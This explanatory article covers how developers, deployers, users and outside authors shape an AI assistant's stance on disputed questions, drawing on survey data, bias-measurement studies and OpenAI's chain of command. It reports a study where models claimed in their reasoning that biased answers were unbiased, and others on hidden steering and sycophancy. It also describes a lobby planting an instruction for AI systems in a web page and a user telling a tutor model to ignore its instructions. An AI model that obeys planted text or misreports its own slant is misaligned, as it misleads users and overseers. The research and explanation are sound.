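# Who sets an AI assistant's viewpoint: developers, deployers, users and outside authors

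## How four parties reach an assistant's answers

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many of the questions people ask an assistant have an agreed answer, but informed people disagree about others, such as whether a city should cap rents. An answer to a disputed question can favour one side through its verdict, what it stresses or what it leaves out, and so can a refusal to answer. The side the assistant favours is its viewpoint, or stance, on that question.

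Four parties can shape an assistant's answers. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is the business or person who builds a product on someone else's model, such as a bank with a help desk or a charity with an advice page. The user talks to the finished product. An outside author writes something that reaches the assistant, such as a news article or a lobby group's web page, but takes no part in the conversation. OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer", which can cause confusion, and Anthropic uses the term "operator". One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when someone uses ChatGPT directly.

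### How many people ask

By the most careful count, few people use an assistant specifically for election information. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and 8% said they used chatbots for that purpose (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, three-quarters wanted candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a summary by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Those who wanted voting suggestions make up about 3% of adults, which is still several million people, but the 40% figure is based on only 427 respondents and could be off by nearly six points.

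Other surveys give higher numbers. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites estimates ranging from 8% of US adults (Pew) to 40% (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), and attributes the range to how pollsters ask the question. That is plausible, since using a chatbot for this election, planning to ask one about politics, and having used AI for anything election-related are three different things to report.

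For viewpoints, the 8% is better treated as a minimum. Someone who asks whether rent caps work is not looking for election information and probably wouldn't tell a pollster they were, yet the answer may well favour a side. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of US adults search for information with chatbots and that 60% read the AI summaries above search results. The Center for Information Technology Policy also cites Potter and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that conversations with chatbots may sway voters' opinions.

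The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a conversation in which a self-described liberal Democrat asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help voting strategically to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. The voter had stated her side, progressive groups had written the sort of guide she asked for, and Anthropic had trained the model that turned these into a recommendation. Readers cannot tell from the exchange alone how much each contributed.

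### From predicting text to answering questions

Every assistant is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes p(next token | context; weights), where the context is all the text the model is given at that moment and the weights are the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again, until the answer ends.

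In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers an enormous body of text from web pages, books and other sources. The developer then adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If most of the text treats rent caps as a mistake, the model becomes more likely to continue "Rent caps tend to" with a criticism, even though nobody at this stage specifies a view on them. The pretrained model can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

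Behavioural training then teaches the model to answer questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains that OpenAI trains them further on text formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. Developers commonly add preference training, in which people, or another model working from written guidelines, compare several answers to the same question. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. A viewpoint can enter here deliberately, through a guideline on what a good political answer looks like, or unintentionally, through the tastes of whoever compares the answers. The developer's control is imperfect, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*.

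Once training ends, the weights stay as they are until the developer releases a new version, and everything else that can move an answer has to enter through the context. The two routes differ in reach and in visibility. A change to the weights affects every product built on the model, and no one can read it off the way one reads a sentence. A change to the context affects one product or one conversation, and it exists as text that somebody could, in principle, show to somebody else. (The line between the parties blurs a little here. Deployers who train a model further themselves, as models with downloadable weights allow, take over part of the developer's role.)

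### The channels in order

The four parties influence an assistant's answers through seven channels. The table lists them roughly in the order they take effect, though an assistant may search the web several times in one conversation or load its notes on a user halfway through.

| Channel | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outside authors write it; the developer selects and filters it | The developer; others see only what the developer discloses |
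| Behavioural training | The developer | The developer; the public sees whatever rules it publishes |
| Developer's system prompt | The developer | The developer; often neither deployer nor user |
| Deployer's prompt | The deployer | The deployer, and potentially the developer; usually not the user |
| Saved memory | The user's past conversations supply it; whoever built the memory feature decides what it keeps | The user, in part |
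| User's message | The user | The user, and potentially the deployer and developer |
| Retrieved pages | Outside authors write them; the search tool and the deployer's settings narrow the choice | Anyone who opens the page, if the assistant cites it |

A system prompt is text that the developer or the deployer places before the conversation. It may set a tone, restrict the subject matter or prescribe a stance. OpenAI's format labels every message with its source: "system" for OpenAI's own text, "developer" for the deployer's, "user" for the person asking, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for whatever a program such as a web search returns. OpenAI ranks these sources by authority, so an instruction does not take priority merely because it came last.

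Parties lower in this chain see much less than those above them. OpenAI writes that deployers may not know that its system messages exist, let alone what they contain. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools, but may not know about the instructions from OpenAI and the deployer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows users and deployers at most a summary of it. In very long ChatGPT conversations, the software drops part of the history, so users may not know which of their own messages the model still receives. The model's view is also limited, because when a deployer connects its own product to OpenAI's models, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate user or only the deployer typing test questions.

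Memory is the newest of these channels and perhaps the easiest to overlook. ChatGPT's memory system summarizes a person's earlier conversations and uses the summary to tailor later answers, even if the person never asked it to remember anything, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy. Users can switch memory off, but the Center reports that models can often still see their full name, approximate location and some usage data. The Center's audit of 160 accounts found that answers with memory on leaned slightly towards the user's party. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec with the version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version adds guidance on how the model should use memories and other context to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core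 Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

Retrieval means fetching text from outside during the conversation. The model writes a search query, a program runs it, and the program pastes text from one or more pages into the context. That text is then in the same stream of tokens as the charity's instructions and the user's question. Only the labels, and the training that teaches the model to respect them, keep the model from treating a sentence on a stranger's web page as an instruction.

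This is why the same model can give different answers in different places. Researchers often test models through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions straight to the model. The Center for Information Technology Policy objects that such tests miss what people see in the product, where the company has added its own instructions, search tools and personalisation. An API test can therefore be good evidence about the model's weights but weak evidence about what a particular voter reads.

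### One question about rent

Suppose a tenants' charity builds a housing assistant on a commercial model and tells the assistant in its prompt to favour rent caps. A woman who mentions that she lets out a flat asks whether the city should cap rents. The assistant runs a search and reads a page on which a property lobby argues that caps drive landlords out of the market.

An assistant might answer a question about rent caps with "Caps protect sitting tenants from sudden increases, though some landlords may stop letting." It might instead answer, "Caps may lead some landlords to stop letting, though they protect sitting tenants from sudden increases." The two answers give the same facts, and the order alone tilts each one. Any of the four parties could have produced either order.

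The developer had the first chance to influence this answer. It could have trained the model to present both sides of any political dispute without taking one, or to follow the majority view among economists. Either habit would show in the answer even if the charity had written no instructions. The developer could also have put a similar instruction in its own system prompt, which the charity might never see.

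The charity has the most direct means, since it can ask the assistant for the stance it wants. Less visibly, it could restrict the search tool to its own briefings or instruct the assistant not to discuss the supply of rental housing. The woman would then read an answer that sounded fair but lacked one consideration, and nothing on her screen would show that it was missing.

The woman can ask outright for the case against caps, but she can also influence the answer without meaning to. Her remark about the flat may be enough to make the assistant lean towards what a landlord would like to hear, which is called sycophancy when the user hasn't asked for it. If the charity's product keeps a memory, a remark she made a month ago could have the same effect.

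The last party, the lobby, can publish a well-sourced page on how landlords respond to rent caps. If the page shifts the answer because it is informative, the assistant has done what a good researcher does. The lobby can also hide a line in the page instructing AI systems to tell readers that caps fail. Or it might have published so much, years earlier, that its arguments became a noticeable part of what the model learned in pretraining. The lobby usually cannot tell whether any assistant has read its work or what effect it had.

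### Power and right

A party has the power to move an assistant's viewpoint if acting differently would have made the answer favour a different side, or the same side less strongly. For example, an experimenter can test this causal claim by changing the charity's prompt, holding everything else fixed, asking the question fifty times with each prompt and comparing the answers. Whether the party has the right to move the viewpoint is a question of legitimacy, which such experiments cannot settle.

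In the rent case, what a party can do differs from what it is entitled to do. The lobby's hidden line may succeed, though hardly anyone would defend it. The landlord has a plausible claim to know that she is talking to a campaigner's assistant, but she cannot read the prompt that makes it one. The charity's case is harder to judge, because it may argue for caps in a leaflet as forcefully as it likes, and an assistant on its own website looks like an extension of the leaflet unless visitors take it for a neutral adviser.

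Published rules grant permission, which is easy to mistake for a right. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Deployers then direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what remains. This division may be sensible, but the party with the most power over the result drew it up, and publishing it does not show that the company was entitled to do so. The charity could truthfully tell the landlord that the developer's rules allow its instruction, and she could still ask whether the charity had treated her fairly.

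## What an assistant's viewpoint is and how it is measured

An assistant's viewpoint is the side its answers favour on a disputed question. Describing it doesn't require claiming that the model believes anything, and researchers who measure viewpoints are often careful not to claim this. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses "ideology" to mean a pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists classify a senator by her votes.

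### What counts as a viewpoint

"Landlords withdrew 400 flats last year" is a factual claim, because evidence can settle it. Whether the city should cap rents also depends on how much weight sitting tenants deserve against people still looking for a flat. Factual claims and value judgments can be hard to separate in practice. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values influence the information they give on practical questions, and that the models often don't tell the user. In one test involving rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that their answers were unbiased when the answers were biased. A housing assistant that always picked the lowest credible figure for withdrawn flats would be making factual claims, but its answers would still favour caps.

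An assistant's tone is separate from its viewpoint, since both curt and friendly answers can be balanced or one-sided. A role that the user requests is also separate. If a student asks for a speech against rent caps, the student has chosen the side, so the speech is poor evidence of what the assistant would have favoured otherwise.

Answers without a verdict are harder to classify. Suppose an assistant lists six drawbacks of rent caps and one benefit, then says the choice is the reader's. The list is lopsided, but the evidence may be too, and deciding how many benefits belong on the list means taking a position on rent caps. Researchers can avoid this by comparing answers with each other instead of with an ideal list. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much they pay in rent, once as a user leaning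 towards "acceptable" and once as a user leaning towards "not acceptable". The model offered both users a test of their view. It told the one leaning towards "not acceptable" that a blanket rule was "probably too absolute", and gave the other a slightly more careful version of what they already thought. Each reply looks like ordinary help on its own, but together they push both users towards "acceptable".

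A refusal favours a side when it is selective, for example if an assistant will draft a letter against rent caps but not one in favour. If the assistant just won't say whether a city with no cap should introduce one, one could argue that its silence supports the status quo and so helps landlords. That conclusion seems hasty, because a reader who wanted caps before the refusal still wants them afterwards.

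Declining to answer is also different from answering "no". Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official information on 48 Swiss referenda and told them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a short German summary but only 13% when given the full text, which looks more like an erratic filter than a position. Grok 4.20 voted No on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Preferring the existing law is a position that informed people hold, so these votes do express a viewpoint, even though a left-right scale could easily place it near the middle.

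### Political questionnaires

Many researchers measure viewpoints with questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), going from one extreme answer to the other on an economic item moves the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social item, so a few unstable economic answers can shift a model a long way. Studies using this test and similar ones usually place models left of centre.

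Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much the result depends on procedure. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to pick one of the four options. Without that pressure, all ten models they tested gave many replies that the test cannot score, and most of the unscorable replies they sampled argued both sides. They reasoned that if a model takes a side only when pressed, the side it picks is weak evidence about the model.

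Wording also mattered. Asking one Mistral model how it "perceives" the propositions, rather than for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Röttger and colleagues then asked two models for free text, such as a blog post. On roughly a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and they never switched in the other direction. This suggests that their multiple-choice answers partly reflected a tendency to agree with any proposition they were shown. The models are old now, but *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that phrasing changes the scores, while the settings that control randomness have little effect.

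Models may also infer from the format who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, had six models describe the likely author of a bare survey question, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrat-preferred answer 75% of the time. Their answers shift a good deal when the asker states a different political identity. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that a model's account of its own guess may not match what drives its answers. Still, a questionnaire score may partly reflect how a model answers an imagined academic, which may differ from how it answers a tenant asking about rent.

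Barmettler tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their votes on concrete proposals put to referendum. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, but on the referenda most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's questionnaire position did not predict which way its votes leaned (ρ = −0.25), though with only eight usable models the test could have detected only a very strong link. The overall shift away from left-wing parties is better evidence that questionnaire answers do not predict votes. Barmettler suggests that left-wing parties more often want change, so a model that responds more cautiously to specific bills will look more centrist without having moved to the right.

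Questionnaires do pick up something consistent, however. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompts and found agreement of about 0.7 with the original answers on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found that a moderate average can hide strongly partisan answers that cancel out across topics, and that the same models look moderate compared with members of Congress but strongly liberal compared with most voters. More items would help with some of these problems. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the few dozen statements of a typical questionnaire with thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. This makes the results depend less on any one phrasing or on an expert's choice of questions, but voting on a motion is still very different from having a conversation.

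### Arguing a side and giving advice

Another method is to request an argument for each side and compare the results. Companies use such paired requests in their own tests of even-handedness. Models tend to comply. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of 107 issues in the Swedish election, reports average compliance of 83% to 93% for six models. The models differed much more when the task was neutral. GPT produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the issues, far more than the other models did overall. A good result on paired requests shows that a model can argue both sides, but not which side it would favour when somebody wants help deciding.

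Pradhan and colleagues designed their experiment around that gap. They assembled 220 questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each came with two opposing one-sentence positions. They put the questions to six models in four framings, always in a fresh conversation so that one answer could not influence the next:

- **Forced choice.** The model sees both positions and has to come down on one. The side it picks over six attempts counts as its own.
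- **Advocacy.** The user requests the strongest good-faith argument for one position.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has "been asked" the question, leans towards one position and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice.** The user leans towards one position, as before, but now has to make the decision personally.

Two further models judged each reply on a scale from −4, for full support of one position, to +4, for full support of the other. Their scores correlated at 0.98. Pradhan and colleagues then flipped the signs where necessary so that a positive score always meant support for the model's own side. Write s₁ for the score when the user leans towards the model's side (or requests an argument for it), and s₂ for the score when the user leans the other way. The two measures are:

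m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Own influence, m, is how far the replies favour the model's side, whichever side the user takes. Ask influence, d, is how far they follow the side the user states. Suppose a model prefers rent caps, and positive scores favour its side. Its reply to a user who also prefers caps scores +3, and its reply to a user who opposes them scores −1. Then m = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and d = (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The replies average one point towards the model's side, and the user's stated side moves them two points up or down from that average. A model that always takes the user's side has m = 0 and d = 4, and one that always gives its own opinion has m = 4 and d = 0.

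In the advocacy framing all six models came close to total compliance, with an average d of 3.87 and an m near zero. The hypothetical framing separated them sharply. These are the results for public policy:

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
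| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Adding the two measures gives the average score of replies to users who share the model's side, and subtracting them gives the average for users who don't. For Ministral, these averages are about +3.3 and −2.7, so both groups get replies that argue for their own view. For Grok, they are about +2.9 and +0.1, so users who agree with it get firm support, while those who disagree get a reply that is, on average, roughly even. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which fits some questions better than it fits the average. On cancelling student debt, all six of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

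In the advice framing, where the user has to act, d fell by about half a point on average across models and topics, while m stayed about the same. Every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. But some of the questions outside policy are hardly contested, such as whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing, and a high m on those may simply reflect good advice. The policy results are therefore a better guide to viewpoints as defined above.

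In the hypothetical framing, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse both reach no verdict in about 88% of policy replies. Under forced choice, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse therefore has strong positions that it leaves out of its replies, while Sonnet has far fewer. "Conceals", the word Pradhan and colleagues use for Muse's behavior, sounds worse than the evidence warrants. Muse's own influence on policy is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a judge with strong politics who rules impartially would produce the same result. If later training weakened this restraint, Muse would presumably start to push harder than Sonnet.

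Across all topics, 31% of replies in the hypothetical framing criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those critical replies never stated a view as the model's own. One-sided criticism appeared in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side and in 16% when the user leaned towards it, so it wasn't just rigorous testing of whatever the user thought.

The 85% figure covers both replies with a hidden slant and replies that state a blunt verdict in an impersonal voice, so it does not measure hidden persuasion alone. A reply counted as disclosure only if it presented a view as the model's own. "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" does not qualify, although its position is clear. Disclosure rates also varied widely between models, with Sonnet disclosing a view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%.

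The scoring can also miss a tilt that is there. The judges had instructions to ignore style, confidence and emphasis, and to score only the substantive support for each side, so the two earlier answers about rent caps, tilted only by the order of their facts, might both score zero.

### Looking inside the model

To check whether forced choice creates the side it is meant to detect, Pradhan and colleagues examined Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the three models whose weights anyone can download. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a yes-or-no label. The probe predicted whether the position in the prompt matched the side the model picks under forced choice, and they tested it on questions it had not seen in training.

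On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Ministral follows users more closely than the other models do, so its replies show very little of the side the probe identifies. Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, and probes trained on four topic areas worked on the fifth.

That shows the information is present, but the model might not use it. Pradhan and colleagues therefore tried steering, which means altering the activations while the model writes. They averaged the activations separately for when the model agrees with the user and when it disagrees, and found the direction v from the disagreement average to the agreement average. At two layers they added −y·k·Δ·v, which always pushes the model away from its own position. Here Δ is the normal gap between the two averages, k is the strength of the push (3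 at full dose), and y is +1 when the model agrees and −1 when it disagrees.

In the hypothetical framing, steering moved Qwen's average from +1.29 to −1.76. It also reversed Ministral's replies but barely changed Muse's. Random steering of the same size did not have this effect. In the advocacy framing, the same steering changed very little, and all three models kept arguing their assigned side. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the model registers agreement or disagreement in every framing, and that training sets an "output policy" for how much of it appears in the reply.

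This is good evidence for Qwen and reasonable evidence for Ministral. At full dose, about half of Ministral's steered replies were garbled and had to be excluded, but at half the dose 96% were kept and the effect was in the same direction. The probe may also measure something broader than agreement, such as how strongly the model is behaving as an assistant. Grok, GPT and Sonnet are untested because the method requires access to the weights.

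### Wording and language

Each of the framings above used one English template, and other studies give reason to worry about that. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question directly, then tried adding an opposing argument, adding arguments from both sides, reversing the question and, where they could, translating it into local languages. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model kept its stance under every method it could handle. Mistral-7B changed its stance on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. GPT-5 first answered that democratic aspirations were the main driver of the Arab Spring, but reversed its answer after a short counterargument.

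Some of these changes are not really inconsistencies. Alali and colleagues treat "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" and "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" as opposites, but a person can say yes to both. Changing an answer after hearing an argument isn't obviously a fault either, though a single sentence is little reason to change it.

The language results are harder to dismiss. On seven issues involving countries with different languages, 36.7% of the stances reversed when the language changed. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed outside English, although some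 of these were between models with very close scores. The broad pattern held with a new translation of the questionnaire.

They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five Western European languages, so the effect is not universal. It seems to depend a lot on the model. In the Swiss referenda, Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages 98% of the time, while Mistral Large did so only 50% of the time.

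Researchers can also mistake a lean caused by the wording of their prompts for the model's own. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing test prompts. Templated prompts insert a fixed phrase for the topic into many sentence patterns, such as "give me a description of [X]". Another model wrote each synthetic prompt from scratch, using real conversations as examples. Three judge models scored the replies from −2 to +2. On neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini averaged −1.63 with templates, a strong lean towards urgency, and −0.39 with synthetic prompts. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, its replies averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with synthetic prompts.

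Chalkidis traces the gap mainly to the inserted phrases. A phrase like "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" has to fit dozens of sentences and already contains a judgement, so the model is answering a leading question. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of the gap, and on other topics the method made little difference when the request was neutral. The synthetic prompts are probably closer to real use, since human readers found them about as believable as real ones, although a single model wrote them all. Even a score of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean that every answer was balanced, that the model declined to take a position, or that answers favouring opposite sides cancelled out.

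### One viewpoint or several

If a model's answers change with the framing, wording and language, it may be a mistake to say it has a viewpoint. Aldahoul and colleagues take roughly this position, writing that a model has "a family of conditional response distributions", meaning a different spread of likely answers for each role and set of instructions, and no single ideology. On this reading, the side a model picks when forced to choose is only its response to being forced, and is no more its own view than the side it argues on request.

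On the other reading, a model has a viewpoint and expresses it to different degrees, much as a barrister can argue for either party and still have personal opinions. The probe and steering results support this reading, because the same signal appears in every framing but affects only some of the replies. What models write is also somewhat stable. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models which rarely took a stance on plain political statements did take one under role-play, but their alignment scores varied by an average of only 3.63 points on a 20-point scale across the stages of a conversation.

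It matters a great deal whether a model picks the same side in a forced choice when the wording or language changes. Pradhan and colleagues found that a model split evenly over its six attempts in only 13 of 1,320 cases, but all the attempts used the same English template. Repeating the forced choice in several languages would help, especially if the choice changed while the probe's reading stayed the same. For now, the answer probably differs by question. In the study by Alali and colleagues, no model changed its stance on the blockade of Qatar under any method, but o3-mini was neutral on Kashmir only when asked directly, and not under any of the four other methods. Röttger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, placing the models they tested somewhere between a stable persona and a collection of possible characters.

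How much influence each party has over an answer depends on which reading is correct. If a model has a side, the developer's training determines what that side is and how much of it shows in each kind of conversation. If it has only a spread of possible answers, training still sets the spread, but deployers and users select from it through their wording, often without knowing it.

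## Written rules on whose instructions count

A principal is a party whose instructions an assistant is meant to act on. In the rent example, the company that trained the model, the charity and the landlord are all principals. The lobby isn't one, however good its web page is. A principal hierarchy ranks the principals so the assistant knows what to do when the charity and the landlord want different answers.

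OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document that includes a ranking of whose instructions take priority. These documents describe how a model should behave, so they are good evidence of what each company permits but only indirect evidence of what its models do.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. Every instruction that might apply to a conversation, whether it comes from the *Model Spec* or from a message, has one of five levels of authority, and all other text has no authority. The table follows the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), where "developer" means the deployer.

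| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec and the detailed policies within it | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages can also change the Spec's system-level rules |
| Developer | The deployer's messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; the deployer can explicitly replace the defaults |
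| User | The user's messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; the user or the deployer can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Only the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, files, images and the assistant's own earlier replies | These count as information unless a principal delegates authority to them |

Users can override a guideline implicitly, but they must explicitly ask to override a user-level default. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The difference matters a lot for viewpoints because OpenAI puts objectivity at the user level. When a landlord mentions her flat, the model is therefore not supposed to slant its answer toward landlords. If objectivity were a guideline, the model could treat her remark as an implicit request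 for a slanted answer, and it would be hard to tell sycophancy from obedience.

The present order dates from September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the top level used to be called Platform and had the same authority as System. OpenAI renamed it Root and moved it above System, so a system message that OpenAI adds to one product can no longer cancel a root rule. OpenAI can still rewrite the root rules. It revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so a deployer or user who relies on a particular rule has to keep checking that it is still there.

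Mowshowitz considers the ranking "fundamentally unchanged" in the newest version of the Spec, dated October 29, 2026. The Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, and overriding a user-level rule still takes an explicit instruction. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI did adjust some behavioural defaults, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists a new principle about helping users to understand and decide for themselves. The details below come from the October 2025 text unless a later version is named.

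### Settling a conflict step by step

When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to work out which of them apply:

1. Collect the candidates. These are all the instructions in the Spec and all the unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages that tells the model to do something.
2. Give each candidate the level of the Spec section or message that contains it.
3. Drop any candidate that conflicts with an applicable higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.
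4. Follow the rest. If the model is unable to carry out one of them, it should say so and do what it can.

In the third step, the model should drop a candidate instruction that conflicts with the evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, even if the wording allows it. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose user asks for the latest sports news. The deployer never prohibited sports, but the request is outside what the app is for, so the model should offer a recipe instead. In another example, a deployer sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

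In the rent example, the candidates are the Spec's objectivity default, the charity's instruction to favour caps and the landlord's question. The default has user-level authority and the charity has explicitly replaced it at the developer level, so it no longer applies. The landlord asked whether the city should cap rents but didn't ask for a neutral answer, so her question doesn't conflict with the charity's instruction. Both apply, and the assistant answers in favour of caps. If the lobby's page contains an instruction for AI systems to say that caps fail, that instruction isn't a candidate, because it arrived as a tool result.

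The right response is less clear if the landlord asks for the best case against caps. Under a strict reading of "favour rent caps", the assistant would refuse or give her a weak version of the case. But the model is also supposed to consider what the charity wants to achieve, and a tenants' charity might be happy for visitors to hear the opposing case as long as the assistant ends up on its side. The Spec leaves this to the model's judgement, so a charity that cares about the outcome would do well to state in its prompt how the assistant should handle such requests.

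OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level text affect how it interprets higher-level rules, whether that text contains a command, a moral appeal or clever logic. This prevents people from arguing their way around those rules, but it also means that a user with a good argument that a deployer's instruction is unfair cannot win that argument inside the conversation.

### Where the viewpoint rules sit

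OpenAI's first viewpoint rule forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own". Steering can include leaving out viewpoints, selectively stressing some of them or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. A separate root rule restricts the model to goals that follow from the chain of command and bars it from adopting revenue for OpenAI as a goal. If a user who is short of money asks whether to upgrade from the free plan, the model should set out both options and may well say that the free one is enough.

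The words "of its own" limit this rule. It doesn't prevent an assistant from favouring rent caps because a charity told it to, since that agenda is the charity's. In OpenAI's retail example, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers who ask about them back to the shop's products. The approved reply follows these instructions. Few customers would object, since they know they are using the shop's assistant. The same kind of instruction is more troubling on a housing advice page, where readers could mistake one-sided advice for neutral advice.

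The second rule is the objectivity default, which varies with the kind of question:

- On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence and stress the best-supported position.
- On matters of taste, it can simply chat.
- On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- On fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

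On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI says the model should present the strongest argument for each position and give positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. If most voters in a city favour rent caps and most economists oppose them, public acceptance would justify giving the case for caps more attention, while the evidence might justify giving it less. OpenAI also doesn't say whose acceptance counts, so two models could follow this rule and still give noticeably different answers.

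The user can override the default by asking for one side. OpenAI approves of the model writing a persuasive speech for a political candidate, and it wants the model to take part in role-play and creative work without imposing an objective view. This follows from a broad rule about intellectual freedom, which says the assistant should not avoid topics in a way that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

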